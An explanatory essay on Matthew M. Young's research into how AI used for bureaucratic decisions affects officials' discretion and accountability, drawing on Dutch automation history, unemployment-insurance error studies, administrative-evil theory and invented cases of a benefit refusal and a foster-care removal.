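# Matthew M. Young on Human Accountability When AI Replaces Bureaucratic Judgment

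## Administrative discretion and what changes when AI exercises it

Matthew M. Young is an assistant professor of public administration at Leiden University in the Netherlands. His university profile page, *Matt Young*, lists his main subject as how public bodies put innovations into practice, particularly artificial intelligence (AI). Before he took up this subject, he spent over ten years as a software engineer, product manager and consultant in Silicon Valley, according to the biography in Bullock and Young (2020), *Risk Management in the AI Era*. He earned his doctorate at the University of Southern California and taught at Syracuse University before joining Leiden.

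Administrative discretion is the room an official has to use judgment when the rules do not settle a case. Young's central question is what happens to that judgment, and to the duty to answer for it, when AI takes over part or all of the decision. Most of his papers on AI date from 2019 to 2023. He wrote them with co-authors, most often the public administration scholar Justin Bullock, so the positions in them are shared.

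### What officials decide for themselves

A parking officer who finds a car at an expired meter writes a ticket for a fixed amount and has hardly anything to weigh. A police officer at the door of a house where neighbours have heard a couple fighting has to judge which of two contradictory stories is true, and whether to arrest someone, separate the pair for the night, call a social worker or leave. Procedures help but do not settle these questions. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) use these two tasks as examples in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, the earliest of Young's AI papers. They treat discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions. Bullock and Young tie the amount of discretion to uncertainty. If an agency can spell out every step beforehand, the person doing the task has almost nothing left to decide. Rank matters less than one might expect, because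 executives have routine duties too and frontline staff run into situations that nobody planned for.

Democracies need this kind of judgment. No legislature can foresee every household to which it will send a police officer or a welfare payment, so it delegates the work to people who have to interpret it. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that street-level bureaucrats, the frontline officials such as caseworkers and police officers who apply policy to individual people, also make policy "in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". His 1980 book is the starting point for *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002).

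The distrust has the same source, since nobody elected the caseworker. The English jurist A. V. Dicey saw administrative discretion as a threat to the rule of law, though *Regulatory Discretion* calls it an essential feature of delegation to government departments. Bovens and Zouridis describe a Dutch student-grants office that illustrates the worry. Officials there once gave a young woman a smaller grant than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

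A chain of accountability makes such power tolerable. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature passes a law and assigns an agency to apply it, and the agency instructs an official who decides the case. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The official owes this duty to a superior, the agency to the legislature, and the legislature to the voters. Every link has what economists call a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of controlling someone who acts on your behalf and knows things you do not. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply principal-agent theory to AI in public administration.

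Over the twentieth century, continental European states added many safeguards to this chain. Bovens and Zouridis list a superior's signature, review by legal staff before a decision goes out, formal objections afterwards, appeal to a court, and legal principles such as equality and proportionality. Most of these safeguards assume that a person looked at the case and can give reasons for the outcome.

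### From the caseworker to the software designer

That assumption was already failing before anyone discussed machine learning in government. The Dutch grants office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s. At first the computer stored records and printed letters. But the office had to standardise each step before it could automate the next, and by the early 1980s the official mostly accepted or rejected the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law then fixed the assessment in detail. After that, staff typed in students' forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of organisation a screen-level bureaucracy.

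Later, students began to enter their own data electronically, and the typists began to disappear too. The result is a system-level bureaucracy, an agency in which software decides cases. Its remaining staff build and link systems, manage production, or handle questions and objections.

Speeding fines changed much more abruptly. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor and a judge could each weigh the circumstances later. Then the state moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed the number plate and a central collection agency sent a fixed fine. Under the old system a prosecutor could reduce the fine of a driver who convincingly showed that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this.

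In the street-level office, the official who met the citizen exercised discretion. In the screen-level office, that official kept a little of it. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a follow-up to the 2002 article, describes officials who could still interpret what was on a form, or manipulate what they entered to get the result they wanted. The rest had moved to the people who wrote the detailed rules and the software. In the system-level agency, no official exercises discretion over a routine case. System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts hold it instead, because they have to decide what a vague term in a statute means before they can program it. They can get this wrong, as when the designers of the student-finance system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm and an administrative court rejected their reading of the law.

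Automation brought real gains, since decisions no longer depended on whether an official noticed that someone had come by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully. But they object that a system that leaves no room for prejudice also leaves no room to consider hardship, and that the designers' choices, which amount to a kind of lawmaking, did not get the scrutiny that lawmaking normally gets.

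This account covers only "decision factories", agencies that process large numbers of similar cases under detailed law. It leaves open whether policing, teaching or nursing would change in the same way, so it does not extend to the domestic dispute. Discretion may also shift less neatly than the three stages suggest. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that operational staff in system-level bureaucracies kept some freedom of interpretation, which the technology concealed.

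Within the decision factories, though, the trend held. By 2014 computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Zouridis and colleagues also found a second group with a lot of latitude, the data analysts who look for patterns that suggest fraud or error. Formally, nothing had changed, since ministers and top managers still had to approve every new application. Zouridis and colleagues wanted more research on how much those managers understood of what they approved.

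Bovens and Zouridis proposed several remedies in 2002. Parliament should be able to check how an agency had translated the law into software, citizens should be able to point out circumstances the program had missed, and agencies should publish their decision trees. The last remedy works only if the software uses a decision tree.

### Artificial discretion

Young and colleagues coined the term "artificial discretion" for any case in which "artificial intelligence is used to augment or automate the exercise of administrative discretion". On this reading, a program that adds up a fixed benefit would not qualify, because the calculation requires no judgment. Zouridis and colleagues, who had not yet discussed AI at that point, describe the Dutch child-benefit and tax systems in much the same way, as algorithms that do sums with data from other agencies.

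The difference between older rule-based software and machine learning matters for accountability. In rule-based software, a person writes the criterion, for instance that the agency refuses a claim if household income exceeds a certain amount. A machine-learning system derives its criterion from data. Bullock and Young describe the most common type, the artificial neural network, as layers of connected decision nodes that turn an input into a result. Training repeatedly strengthens the pathways that led to correct results and weakens the others until the network performs reliably. The designer still makes choices that affect people, such as which past cases to train on and what counts as a correct result, but nobody writes the rule that the trained network applies, and possibly nobody can state it. Bullock and Young wrote in 2020 that there was no reliable way to understand why such a system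 reached a particular decision, whereas one could at least ask a human official.

The older software could be opaque too. The rules in the two Dutch systems were in principle ordinary code, but after years of additions and repairs even the IT experts could not isolate them from the rest of the administrative process. An agency has to work to keep its rules legible, and with machine learning it may never have had legible rules in the first place.

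Machine learning also lets software take on more kinds of work. Rule-based automation works well for laws with an if/then structure but poorly for laws that require officials to balance interests. Young and colleagues expected AI to spread to jobs, such as those in law, that had escaped automation because they required specialised cognitive skills. The technology has advanced considerably since 2019, and Wuttke and colleagues describe governments moving from automating routine tasks to using generative and agentic systems, which pursue goals autonomously. The 2019 definition is broad enough to include these systems, although Young and colleagues mostly had in mind prediction, classification and the automation of single tasks.

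"Augment or automate" covers two arrangements that are better kept separate. Under automation, the AI system decides the case without an official. Under decision support, the system informs or recommends, and an official makes the final decision. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, a work on public law, makes the same distinction between an algorithm that may serve a "decision-maker" as a tool and one that may itself be a new decision-maker. Young and his co-authors would choose between the two arrangements largely by how much discretion a task requires.

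The formal distinction between supporting officials and replacing them can blur in the workplace. Bullock and Young warn that a support tool can effectively replace the people it supports if their employer punishes them for departing from its recommendations. The Dutch grants officer of the early 1980s was also formally responsible for every assessment but in practice pressed a button.

### One wrong refusal

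In a hypothetical case, Anna, a part-time cleaner, claims a housing benefit. Her employer paid her four months of back wages in March, so her record for that month shows an income above the limit. The agency refuses her claim, even though the law uses average income over the year and she qualifies on that basis.

Suppose first that a caseworker decided alone and misread the file. Anna can ask for the reasons, and the caseworker must give them. The reasons may be weak or self-serving, but they come from someone who had the facts available and could have decided otherwise. A supervisor can correct the decision and discipline the caseworker if the mistake was careless. Anna can object and go to court, and the agency's leadership answers to the legislature if such mistakes are common.

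In the AI version of this case, a model trained on earlier claims marks Anna as probably ineligible, and the same caseworker signs the refusal. The formal chain of accountability is intact, and the caseworker's name is on the letter. But the true explanation might be that the system recommended refusal, and the caseworker may not know why. The system's designers never saw Anna's file. A manager who tracks how often staff overrule the model also bears some of the blame, but the letter wouldn't show that. Some older evidence suggests that this problem arises in practice. A study by Groothuis and Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis report, found that most errors arose where an expert system gave only incomplete support, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. This finding led Bovens and Zouridis to suggest that the half-automated office might be constitutionally the worst of their three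 forms. The systems studied were rule-based, so the finding applies to machine learning only by analogy.

Under full automation, no official looked at the claim. The agency is still responsible, and its senior managers can explain why they approved the system, but they cannot say how Anna's back wages were considered, because nobody considered them. If the software is rule-based, a designer may be able to find the line of code that tests monthly income where the law requires an average. With a machine-learning model, there may be no such line. A court could still overturn the refusal if the law recognises it as a decision. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, Daly discusses *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, in which the majority of an Australian federal court found that there had been no decision. Legislatures in Canada and the United Kingdom have authorised automated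 decisions in certain cases. Daly doubts that this changes much, because the decision-maker must still comply with the rest of administrative law.

Winning might not end Anna's trouble either. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies pass their results to one another, and that in some systems staff could not delete a withdrawn decision and could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

### Young's work on AI since 2019

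The hard case is the caseworker with the AI recommendation, which is close to what Young is studying now. Universiteit Leiden's *Investigating Institutional Diversity and Innovation* describes a project under Young's name that runs from 2024 to 2029 and compares public agencies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Some scholars think technology reduces officials' discretion, while others think it can expand it. The project's hypothesis is that where AI appears to give officials new discretion, features of the system remove most or perhaps all of it in practice. One suspected mechanism is automation bias, users' tendency to favour a machine's answer over their own expertise without noticing. The plan is to test this with interviews, surveys, administrative data and experiments. The project description is the clearest recent statement of Young's thinking on the subject, but so far it offers only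 a hypothesis.

Published work from these years is thin. Universiteit Leiden lists the following papers on AI or automation after the one on artificial discretion:

- *Artificial intelligence, bureaucratic form, and discretion in public service* (2020), by Bullock, Young and Wang
- *Artificial intelligence and administrative evil* (2021), by Young, Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim, on unnecessary harm by people in ordinary organisational roles
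- *The Right Tool for The Job?* (2021), by Young, Himmelreich, Honcharov and Soundarajan, on AI for identifying administrative errors
- *A matter of perspective* (2022), by Huang, Kim, Young and Bullock, on how managers and staff evaluate AI
- *Administrative Errors and Race* (2023), by Compton, Young, Bullock and Greer, on whether technology can reduce inequitable outcomes

The only later item on that list is Giest, Klievink and colleagues (2025), *Handbook on Governance and Data Science*. Young is one of its four editors and co-wrote the introduction, but none of the other 21 chapters. The introduction mentions privacy, the ethical use of data and the need for transparency in algorithmic decisions. Because these points are so general and were made jointly, they do not count as a new position of Young's.

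Young is one of the seven editors of a second book, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, and wrote a chapter on public organisations with Bullock, Huang and Kim. The handbook belongs with the earlier work, because Princeton's library had it online by February 2022 (Bullock and colleagues). Later dates appear elsewhere: one library catalogue dates the print edition 2024, and the publisher's listing for India gives 2025 (Bullock, Chen and colleagues).

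## When automating a public decision is appropriate

In 2019, Young and his co-authors assessed automation one decision task at a time. A decision task is a single occasion on which someone uses discretion to decide something. A housing office can therefore judge separately whether AI is appropriate for recording Anna's claim, deciding whether she qualifies, and setting the office's priorities for next year.

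### Matching the tool to the task

They sort tasks by how much discretion each requires, which rises with uncertainty, and by organisational level. At the micro level, an individual official carries out the task alone. At the meso level, several units of one organisation have to coordinate it, and at the macro level it involves outside bodies such as partner agencies and policymakers. Bullock and Young restated the scheme in 2020 for the IBM Center for The Business of Government. The table combines their examples with the use of AI they recommend for each degree of discretion.

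| Level | Low discretion | Medium discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual (micro) | Data entry, issuing licences or permits | Placing children in foster care, sentencing and parole | Emergency response |
| Organisational (meso) | Facilities operations | Hiring, performance management | Goal setting, strategic planning |
| Institutional (macro) | Statutory obligations | Policy formulation | Crisis response and management |
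| Recommended use of AI | Automation | Decision support, predictive analytics | Generating new data, simplifying complex data, finding relationships |

The matching rule in the bottom row depends only on discretion, which Bullock and Young consider the strongest guide to the right use of AI. The level matters less directly, by affecting how many other people constrain a decision and probably how legitimate the public finds a machine's involvement. Bullock and Young also admit that the three-way divisions are arbitrary cuts in a continuum, so a manager can start from the table but can't classify a task with it alone.

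The case for automating low-discretion work is that it involves little uncertainty, so software will probably do it faster, with fewer errors and at a lower cost per case than people. People who issue permits all day also get bored and make mistakes. However, an agency needs many cases to recover the fixed cost of building a system.

Medium-discretion tasks are harder to automate because their objectives often conflict and the results of a decision are uncertain. Bullock and Young see a technical obstacle and a political one, since agencies and the public are likely to resist giving a machine the final say. In a crisis, the data are poor and the situation keeps changing. AI can help by processing sensor feeds or spotting patterns, but Bullock and Young think people must make the decision, partly because the public wants a person to be accountable for it.

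In the 2019 version, Young and colleagues also allow automation where the quality of decisions varies a lot from one official to another. Read literally, this could override the main rule. They give foster care placement as an example of a decision that officials predict badly. If caseworkers also differ widely in accuracy, the variation test favors automation while the discretion test favors decision support. The 2020 report avoids this conflict by treating variation as one part of measuring effectiveness.

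### Five criteria and a human baseline

The matching rule suggests what kind of tool to consider. To decide whether to adopt it, the authors use five criteria from Lester Salamon's 2002 book *The Tools of Government*:

- Effectiveness is the degree to which a tool achieves a set objective. Bullock and Young advise agencies to fix an acceptable failure rate first, counting both wrong actions and failures to act, and then to run a small trial against the current process.
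- Efficiency is the output an agency gets for a given input. Once a system is running, an additional case costs almost nothing.
- Equity has two parts. A tool should treat everyone equally, and it should redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people.
- Manageability is how easy a tool is to introduce and run. Contracts can prevent an agency from inspecting a vendor's system, and some systems are too opaque for anyone to explain.
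- Legitimacy and political feasibility concern whether the public accepts the tool as appropriate, and whether enough people with the power to block it will let it through.

Bullock and Young want managers to give efficiency less weight than the other four criteria. AI is cheaper for almost any task it can do, so low cost is weak evidence that a particular use is a good idea. A manager with a tight budget may still choose the cheap option and end up with a tool that fails at its purpose. For new uses, they recommend the "Ian Malcom Principle" (their spelling), named after the *Jurassic Park* character who complains that the scientists asked whether they could but never whether they should.

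Bullock and Young's other distinctive choice is to compare a tool with the observed performance of the organisation and its staff. Officials are sometimes prejudiced, and two of them may decide the same case differently, so an agency that rejects every imperfect tool may keep a worse process. A consistent tool might perform better than the workforce as a whole even if it performs worse than the best officials. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, a chapter in the handbook Young co-edited, likewise tell administrators to ask whether AI would outperform the status quo. The 2019 article sets a slightly stricter standard for equity, which requires comparison with full equality as well as with the alternatives.

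This baseline seems right to me in principle, but it is demanding.

An agency has to know how often its officials make mistakes, but many do not measure this. Young, Compton and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, call US unemployment insurance one of the few complex federal programmes with detailed error data over time. Ho, Martin and Perez argue that evaluating administrative systems is a legal requirement of due process.

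### A permit office with two groups

An invented example shows how the criteria can conflict. A city receives 1,000 permit applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. It compares the wrong decisions its officials make with those an AI tool makes on the same applications.

| | Group A (800) | Group B (200) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 48 wrong (6%) | 12 wrong (6%) | 60 wrong (6%) |
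| AI tool | 22 wrong (2.75%) | 18 wrong (9%) | 40 wrong (4%) |

Issuing permits is a low-discretion task, so the matching rule favors automation. The tool is also more effective, making a third fewer errors, although the city should check what kind of errors remain, because refusing a permit to someone who qualifies is a different failure from approving a dangerous building. The tool is much more efficient too, but that counts for little.

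The tool fails on equity. Its error rate for group B is more than three times its rate for group A, while the officials made mistakes at the same rate in both groups. If group B is already disadvantaged, the tool also fails the redistributive part of equity. Comparing the tool with human officials doesn't excuse this, because group B fares worse under the tool than with the city's staff.

A different baseline would make the case harder. Suppose the officials had made 40 errors in group A (5%) and 20 in group B (10%). The same tool would then make fewer errors than the officials in both groups, but it would widen the gap between the groups and so move the city further from full equality.

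Manageability depends on whether the city can find and fix the problem. It would have to record which group applicants belong to, and governments do not always do this. Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff (2023) point out in *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* that some states' unemployment insurance records contain no information on race. One possible cause of the problem is that the training data included too few applications from group B, a weakness Bullock and Young warn about. If a vendor controls the data, the city may be unable to check whether this is the cause.

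Legitimacy is the hardest to predict. Applicants in group B would have good reason to object, and the permit staff might too. Bullock and Young expect replacing low-discretion jobs to be highly contentious even when the gains are clear, because people lose their jobs and public-sector unions are strong.

The framework has no formula for weighing 26 fewer errors in group A against six more in group B. The city could reasonably delay automation, look for the cause of group B's errors and repeat the trial. But that choice is a judgement about fairness, and another city could apply the same five criteria and decide to automate.

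### What the empirical studies test

Young has co-written several studies that test parts of this framework. Three use audits of US unemployment insurance, in which states reinvestigate a random sample of paid and denied claims.

The most direct test of AI began with *The Right Tool for The Job?* in 2021. In the journal article that followed, *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance*, Young, Himmelreich and colleagues (2022) trained seven models on about 780,000 audited claims from 2002 to 2018. The models sorted claims into overpayments, underpayments, errors unrelated to payment, and claims with no error. About 81% of the claims had no error, so a model could be right about four times out of five by labeling every claim "no error".

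The best model was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. It found 49% of the overpayments but only 17% of the underpayments. The researchers then retrained it with a larger penalty for missing rare errors. The retrained model found 82% of overpayments and 50% of underpayments, but it raised far more false alarms. Only 24% of the claims it marked as underpayments were underpayments, and it correctly cleared just 53% of the error-free claims, down from 98%.

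The article concludes that an agency should not let such a system decide by itself, and that the system would work better for choosing which claims human auditors examine. This supports using it to assist auditors, at least with the public data the study had. The study treated the auditors' findings as the correct answers, so it could not show whether a model beats an auditor. The article also defines two measures of equity between groups but reports results for neither.

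Its most useful lesson about effectiveness is that a manager who looked only at overpayments could choose a model that misses most of the people whom the state has wrongly denied money. Federal law pushes states to find overpayments, and no similar mandate covers underpayments. The law professor Gilman criticises a similar "fraud-first presumption" in algorithmic governance. The training data may also be biased, since Young and his co-authors suspect that auditors look harder for overpayments.

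*Administrative Errors and Race* (Compton, Young and colleagues, 2023) examines equity using individual claims from 53 unemployment insurance programmes over the same years. It found that non-white claimants were more likely than white claimants to suffer agency errors that led to underpayment. Automated contact with the agency was associated with fewer errors than face-to-face contact for all groups, including Black and Hispanic claimants, but some disparities remained. As in the second version of the permit example, though in milder form, automation can help everyone without making outcomes equal. The study covers older forms of automation, so it provides little evidence about machine learning.

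In their 2023 study of complexity, Young and colleagues compared the 50 states from 2002 to 2018 and counted errors for which the state agency was at least partly responsible. Such errors affected 7.34% of audited claims. States with more complicated eligibility rules made more of them, and so did states where more people filed electronically. The results table shows about 1.9 more errors for every additional 100 electronic claims in a state's yearly audit sample. (The text gives 4.5, which is the table's figure for a different variable.) Electronic filing made no visible difference where the rules were simple, but where they were complex, the error rate was about 2.5 times as high when electronic filing was common.

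The 2023 race study compares individual claims, while the 2023 complexity study compares whole states and years, so their results can both be true even though they look contradictory. Young and his co-authors acknowledge that states with more electronic filing may also have had less experienced staff or heavier caseloads. The complexity study therefore can't establish that electronic filing caused the errors.

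The matching rule has a gap, because a legal rule can leave an official no discretion and still be very hard to program correctly. In Anna's claim, the law settles how to average her income, but the software can still get it wrong. Gules-Guctas, a researcher at Ohio State University, studied 71 court dockets in which people challenged algorithmic decisions on disability, unemployment and food benefits. Outcomes departed from the law when flawed data, poor design choices or system limits distorted the translation of statutes into code. Low discretion is a reason to consider automation, but the agency also has to check how complicated the rules are.

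Two experiments concern legitimacy inside government. In *A matter of perspective*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran an online simulation with 600 public employees in Taiwan, varying whether participants received help from an AI decision-support tool over 12 rounds. Managers favoured such tools more than staff did before the simulation, and their support grew more during it. Managers' enthusiasm is therefore a poor guide to how staff will react. Another experiment, *AI adoption in public administration*, asked managers about introducing AI and other employees about accepting it, and found that scepticism prevailed. Neither experiment measured public acceptance of AI decisions, which is the larger part of legitimacy as the framework defines it.

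### Which part of the matching rule has aged

The matching rule rests partly on what AI could do around 2019 and partly on who should answer for a decision. Young and his coauthors expected the first part to change. Bullock and Young called the boundary between AI and human discretion "a moving target" and thought it risky to assume that people would always do a given task better. In 2019, Young and colleagues also said it was unclear at what level of discretion AI would become less effective than people.

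That boundary has moved since the 2020 table, which pairs the extraction of new data with high-discretion work such as emergency response. Huber (2026) reported in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* that by March 2026 Michigan's health and human services department had begun using an AI tool to read food-assistance cases. The tool helps employees review each case line by line and check the payment before it goes out. This use of AI in ordinary casework makes the table's pairing look too narrow. The UK's National Audit Office also considers public-sector fraud and error, which it estimates cost £55 billion to £81 billion in 2023–24, a good test case for AI.

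Newer systems also make it harder to assess tasks one at a time. An agentic system of the kind Wuttke and colleagues describe could collect Anna's documents, interpret the income rule and draft the refusal in one run. These steps require different amounts of discretion, and an agency can assess them separately only if it can see where one ends and the next begins.

The Michigan tool better fits the half of the rule that covers decision support, because employees still work through the cases. This is weak evidence that the rule is right, since the department's description doesn't include error rates or how often employees disagree with the tool.

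Older research gives some reason to keep an official involved for the quality of decisions alone. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) studied child abuse hotline screening, where a fault sometimes made the risk tool display the wrong score. Screeners partly compensated by accepting referrals more often when the displayed score was too low. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that decisions made with a risk tool showed much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the tool would have produced alone. But disparities were no smaller or larger than before the tool was introduced, so by the framework's baseline it brought no gain in equity.

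In both studies, a tool gave officials a risk score, and the officials could draw on information the score left out. A system that reads the whole file may shrink that advantage. If it does, the argument for keeping an official will depend more on accountability, which the five criteria cover only indirectly. The ability to explain a decision falls under manageability, and public reluctance falls under legitimacy. If the public became used to machine decisions, the legitimacy objection would weaken, but Anna would still have nobody who could tell her why she was refused.

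In their 2022 article on unemployment insurance, Young and colleagues give the objection a firmer basis by adding a value they call integrity. It includes explaining how the agency reached a decision and keeping control over the data and methods behind high-stakes decisions. They value explanation partly for its own sake, because a democratic government should be able to explain its decisions, and partly because people need explanations to argue their case.

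## How AI can cause harm and obscure responsibility

Young's 2021 article with Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim is about organisations that do people unnecessary harm while their staff see nothing wrong with their work. This is worse than an agency being unable to explain a decision, since the decision may still be correct. The article builds on a theory that predates the current interest in AI.

### Harm by people who do their jobs properly

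The public administration scholars Guy Adams and Danny Balfour developed the theory of administrative evil in *Unmasking Administrative Evil*. Their main case was the Holocaust, which depended on clerks and railway officials as well as killers. They argue that ordinary people can do their jobs as their colleagues expect and still take part in something that a fair-minded outsider, usually looking back much later, would call evil.

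Adams and Balfour call such evil masked when the people involved do not recognise it. *Administrative Evil* (2023), an encyclopedia chapter, points out that everyone can now identify the Holocaust as evil, because the Nazis did it and more than 70 years have passed, but much of it was masked at the time. The most dangerous condition is moral inversion, in which an organisation redefines a harmful act as good, so that conscientious staff carry it out willingly.

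Anna's housing claim shows how administrative evil differs from malice, corruption and error. A caseworker who refuses her out of dislike acts from malice, and one who refuses her for a bribe is corrupt. A caseworker who mistakes her back wages for regular income has made an error, and will probably correct it when she objects. Administrative evil would look more like an office that wrongly refuses hundreds of people in Anna's position while every employee follows instructions, managers report the refusals as savings, and people who complain receive an accurate description of the procedure. An error can grow into administrative evil if the office's staff lose the ability to notice it, so the line between the two is blurred.

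"Evil" is a strong word for refusing a housing claim, and a theory based on genocide may not apply to routine casework. Jun and Lee (2026) face the same difficulty in *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil* when they compare technocracy with totalitarianism. They say the two share mechanisms, such as reducing people to functional categories, but don't claim the two are morally equivalent, which makes the theory easier to defend.

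### Administrative evil as an information problem

Young, Himmelreich, Bullock and Kim interpret administrative evil as a principal-agent problem and use its two standard forms. Adverse selection arises before a principal delegates a task, when the other side knows more than the principal about the quality of what it offers. Moral hazard arises afterwards, when the principal cannot easily observe what the agent does and someone other than the agent bears the consequences of careless work.

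A child protection agency might buy a tool for predicting which children are at risk. If the vendor knows that the tool performed poorly on rural families but the agency does not, the agency may choose it for its price and a good demonstration, which is adverse selection. Once the tool is running, there is also moral hazard, because a caseworker can skip a second home visit and the supervisor will see only that the file contains a score and that the decision agrees with it.

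Governments also buy AI to prevent this kind of problem. Bullock and Young observe that one motive for automation, stated or not, is to stop officials from using their discretion against the organisation's goals or the public's wishes. Replacing a caseworker with software avoids the risk that the caseworker will skip home visits out of laziness, but it makes the agency depend on a vendor, whose work may be harder to check than the caseworker's.

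The four authors look for causes at the individual, organisational and cultural levels. In the imagined agency, a caseworker's habit of trusting the score would be an individual cause, a rule that penalises disagreement an organisational one, and a general belief that numbers are neutral a cultural one. They propose that AI may either raise or lower the risk of administrative evil. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) cites the article for the idea that misused AI may weaken an agency's capacity to improve itself, and that this weakness may help to explain how bureaucracies come to support atrocities.

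The principal-agent reading makes a moral idea easier to study, since a researcher can find out what a vendor disclosed or what a supervisor could see. But principal-agent theory is usually about how a principal can get an agent to do what the principal wants, so it poorly fits the idea's original case, Nazi Germany. Many officials there did what their superiors wanted, and better information at the top would have made the killing more efficient. Schmitz and Bryson see a similar danger in AI, because a new government with harmful aims could use AI surveillance to force officials to obey. They suggest testing in advance whether such a government could quickly turn an agency's systems against the population.

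### One foster care recommendation

Bullock and Young identify several ways AI tools can do harm in agencies with ordinary, legitimate aims. In the following invented case, an agency uses AI to support decisions about foster care placement, as they advise in their framework.

A teacher reports a bruise on Daniel, who is six. The agency's tool rates his household as high risk and recommends foster care. A caseworker visits, hears a believable explanation, meets a grandmother who lives upstairs, and concludes that Daniel is safe at home.

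The tool learned from the agency's records of past removals. Bullock and Young warn that prejudice in old decisions survives in such records as a statistical pattern, which the tool then learns to use to reach the "correct" answer. They cite criminal justice tools that recommended harsher treatment for black defendants than for white ones, even when other strong predictors suggested that the white defendants were more likely to reoffend. If officials used to remove children from Daniel's neighbourhood too readily, his score may reflect their habits. The manager who approved the training data could answer for that choice, but the officials who made the old decisions played no part in deciding Daniel's case.

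His parents' lawyer asks how the tool reached its rating. The vendor's contract protects the model as intellectual property, so the agency can't inspect it. The head of the agency can explain why the agency bought the tool, but not why the tool gave this household its rating. The vendor's engineers know more, but they answer to the vendor, which owes the agency only what the contract requires. Even if the vendor let the agency inspect the system, the engineers might not be able to give a reason that a parent or a judge could dispute.

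Next, a supervisor who has never met the family has to approve the removal. The supervisor sees an address, a short summary and a score. Bullock and Young call this psychological distance. When a tool makes officials and citizens anonymous to each other, officials may use power in oppressive ways that they would find too difficult face to face. *The Challenge of AI Governance for Public Organizations* (Bullock, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a chapter Young co-wrote, also names dehumanisation as a critical challenge. The supervisor can answer for approving the removal, but can give little reason for it except the score.

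The caseworker could still object, but she signs. The agency counts disagreements with the tool in her performance review, and she may lose her job if she overrules it and Daniel is later hurt. If she follows it and the removal was unnecessary, hardly anyone will find out.

In court, the caseworker has to justify a decision she thinks is wrong. The manager, the vendor and the supervisor can each account for part of what happened, but none can account for the whole removal. Schmitz and Bryson use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in the caseworker's position, who take the blame for a system they could not control.

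The mistake is also likely to stay hidden. Once Daniel is in foster care, nobody can observe whether he would have been safe at home. If the agency later retrains the tool on its own decisions, his removal becomes another example of a correct decision. This is masked harm in Adams and Balfour's sense, and it required no malice, corruption or malfunction.

The penalty for disagreeing with the tool causes the most harm here. If the caseworker had been free to overrule it, Daniel would have stayed at home despite the biased records and the secretive vendor. Officials sometimes use that freedom, as the hotline screeners did when they partly corrected for wrong risk scores. Human judgement also fails, and an agency without the tool might have removed a different child by mistake.

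### Whether better design would keep someone responsible

An agency chose every arrangement that trapped Daniel's caseworker, including the contract and the performance review. Schmitz and Bryson's main objection to the idea that AI inevitably dissolves responsibility rests on choices like these. They use the term "ethics sink" for a structure in which responsibility is lost because people wrongly treat an AI system as the responsible party. In their view, these sinks result from decisions about the technology and the institution, and different decisions can prevent them.

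They rule out making the AI system itself responsible. Holding someone responsible works partly because people care about losing their job, their status or their liberty. An operator can edit or delete whatever made an AI system respond to a penalty, so punishing it achieves nothing. They therefore set three requirements:

- Clear and just lines of accountability must lead to human beings.
- The people who work with a system must be able to verify that it functions correctly.
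- AI must not undermine an agency's legitimacy or its stewardship, meaning its ability to provide long-term stability.

The first requirement fits the caseworker's situation well. Schmitz and Bryson say that a responsible person needs both the freedom to decide and something to lose. The caseworker had something to lose but no freedom to decide. An agency that accepted this requirement would have to either stop penalising her for disagreeing or stop holding her responsible.

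The second requirement is harder to meet than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. They argue that an official can check a system's output without understanding how the system works, and their example is a tool that highlights disputed points in two documents. The official can read both documents to see whether the tool was right. A caseworker can't check a prediction about Daniel this way, because it concerns the future, and removing him prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened had he stayed. Schmitz and Bryson do allow for verification within a set range of certainty, so the agency could test how often the tool is right on average. That test would be useful, but it would lack the same information about other children who were removed, and it would not tell the caseworker whether Daniel is an exception.

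Young and his co-authors are closer to this position than the title of their article suggests. They think AI can also lower the risk of administrative evil, so they cannot regard lost responsibility as built into the technology. Adverse selection helps explain why agencies end up with bad designs, because sellers know more about the systems than buyers do. Schmitz and Bryson add that agencies that believe AI is necessarily opaque may stop demanding anything better, and so end up with opaque systems. But treating the problem as one of missing information does not help when nobody can obtain the information, such as what Daniel's life at home would have been like.

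### Why AI may affect auditors and police differently

The way an agency already works also limits how it can design its use of AI. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) study this by comparing two very different uses of AI, in health insurance auditing and in policing. They ask how AI changes the form of a bureaucracy, from street-level through screen-level to system-level, and how that form changes the use of AI.

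They conclude that AI's effect on discretion is "nonlinear and nonmonotonic as a function of bureaucratic form". Nonlinear means that equal steps along the scale do not change the effect by equal amounts. Nonmonotonic means that the effect does not keep moving in one direction. Suppose AI reduced officials' discretion by 1 point in a street-level agency, 5 in a screen-level agency and 2 in a system-level agency. In this invented example, the effect is nonlinear because the steps are +4 and −3, and nonmonotonic because the loss rises and then falls.

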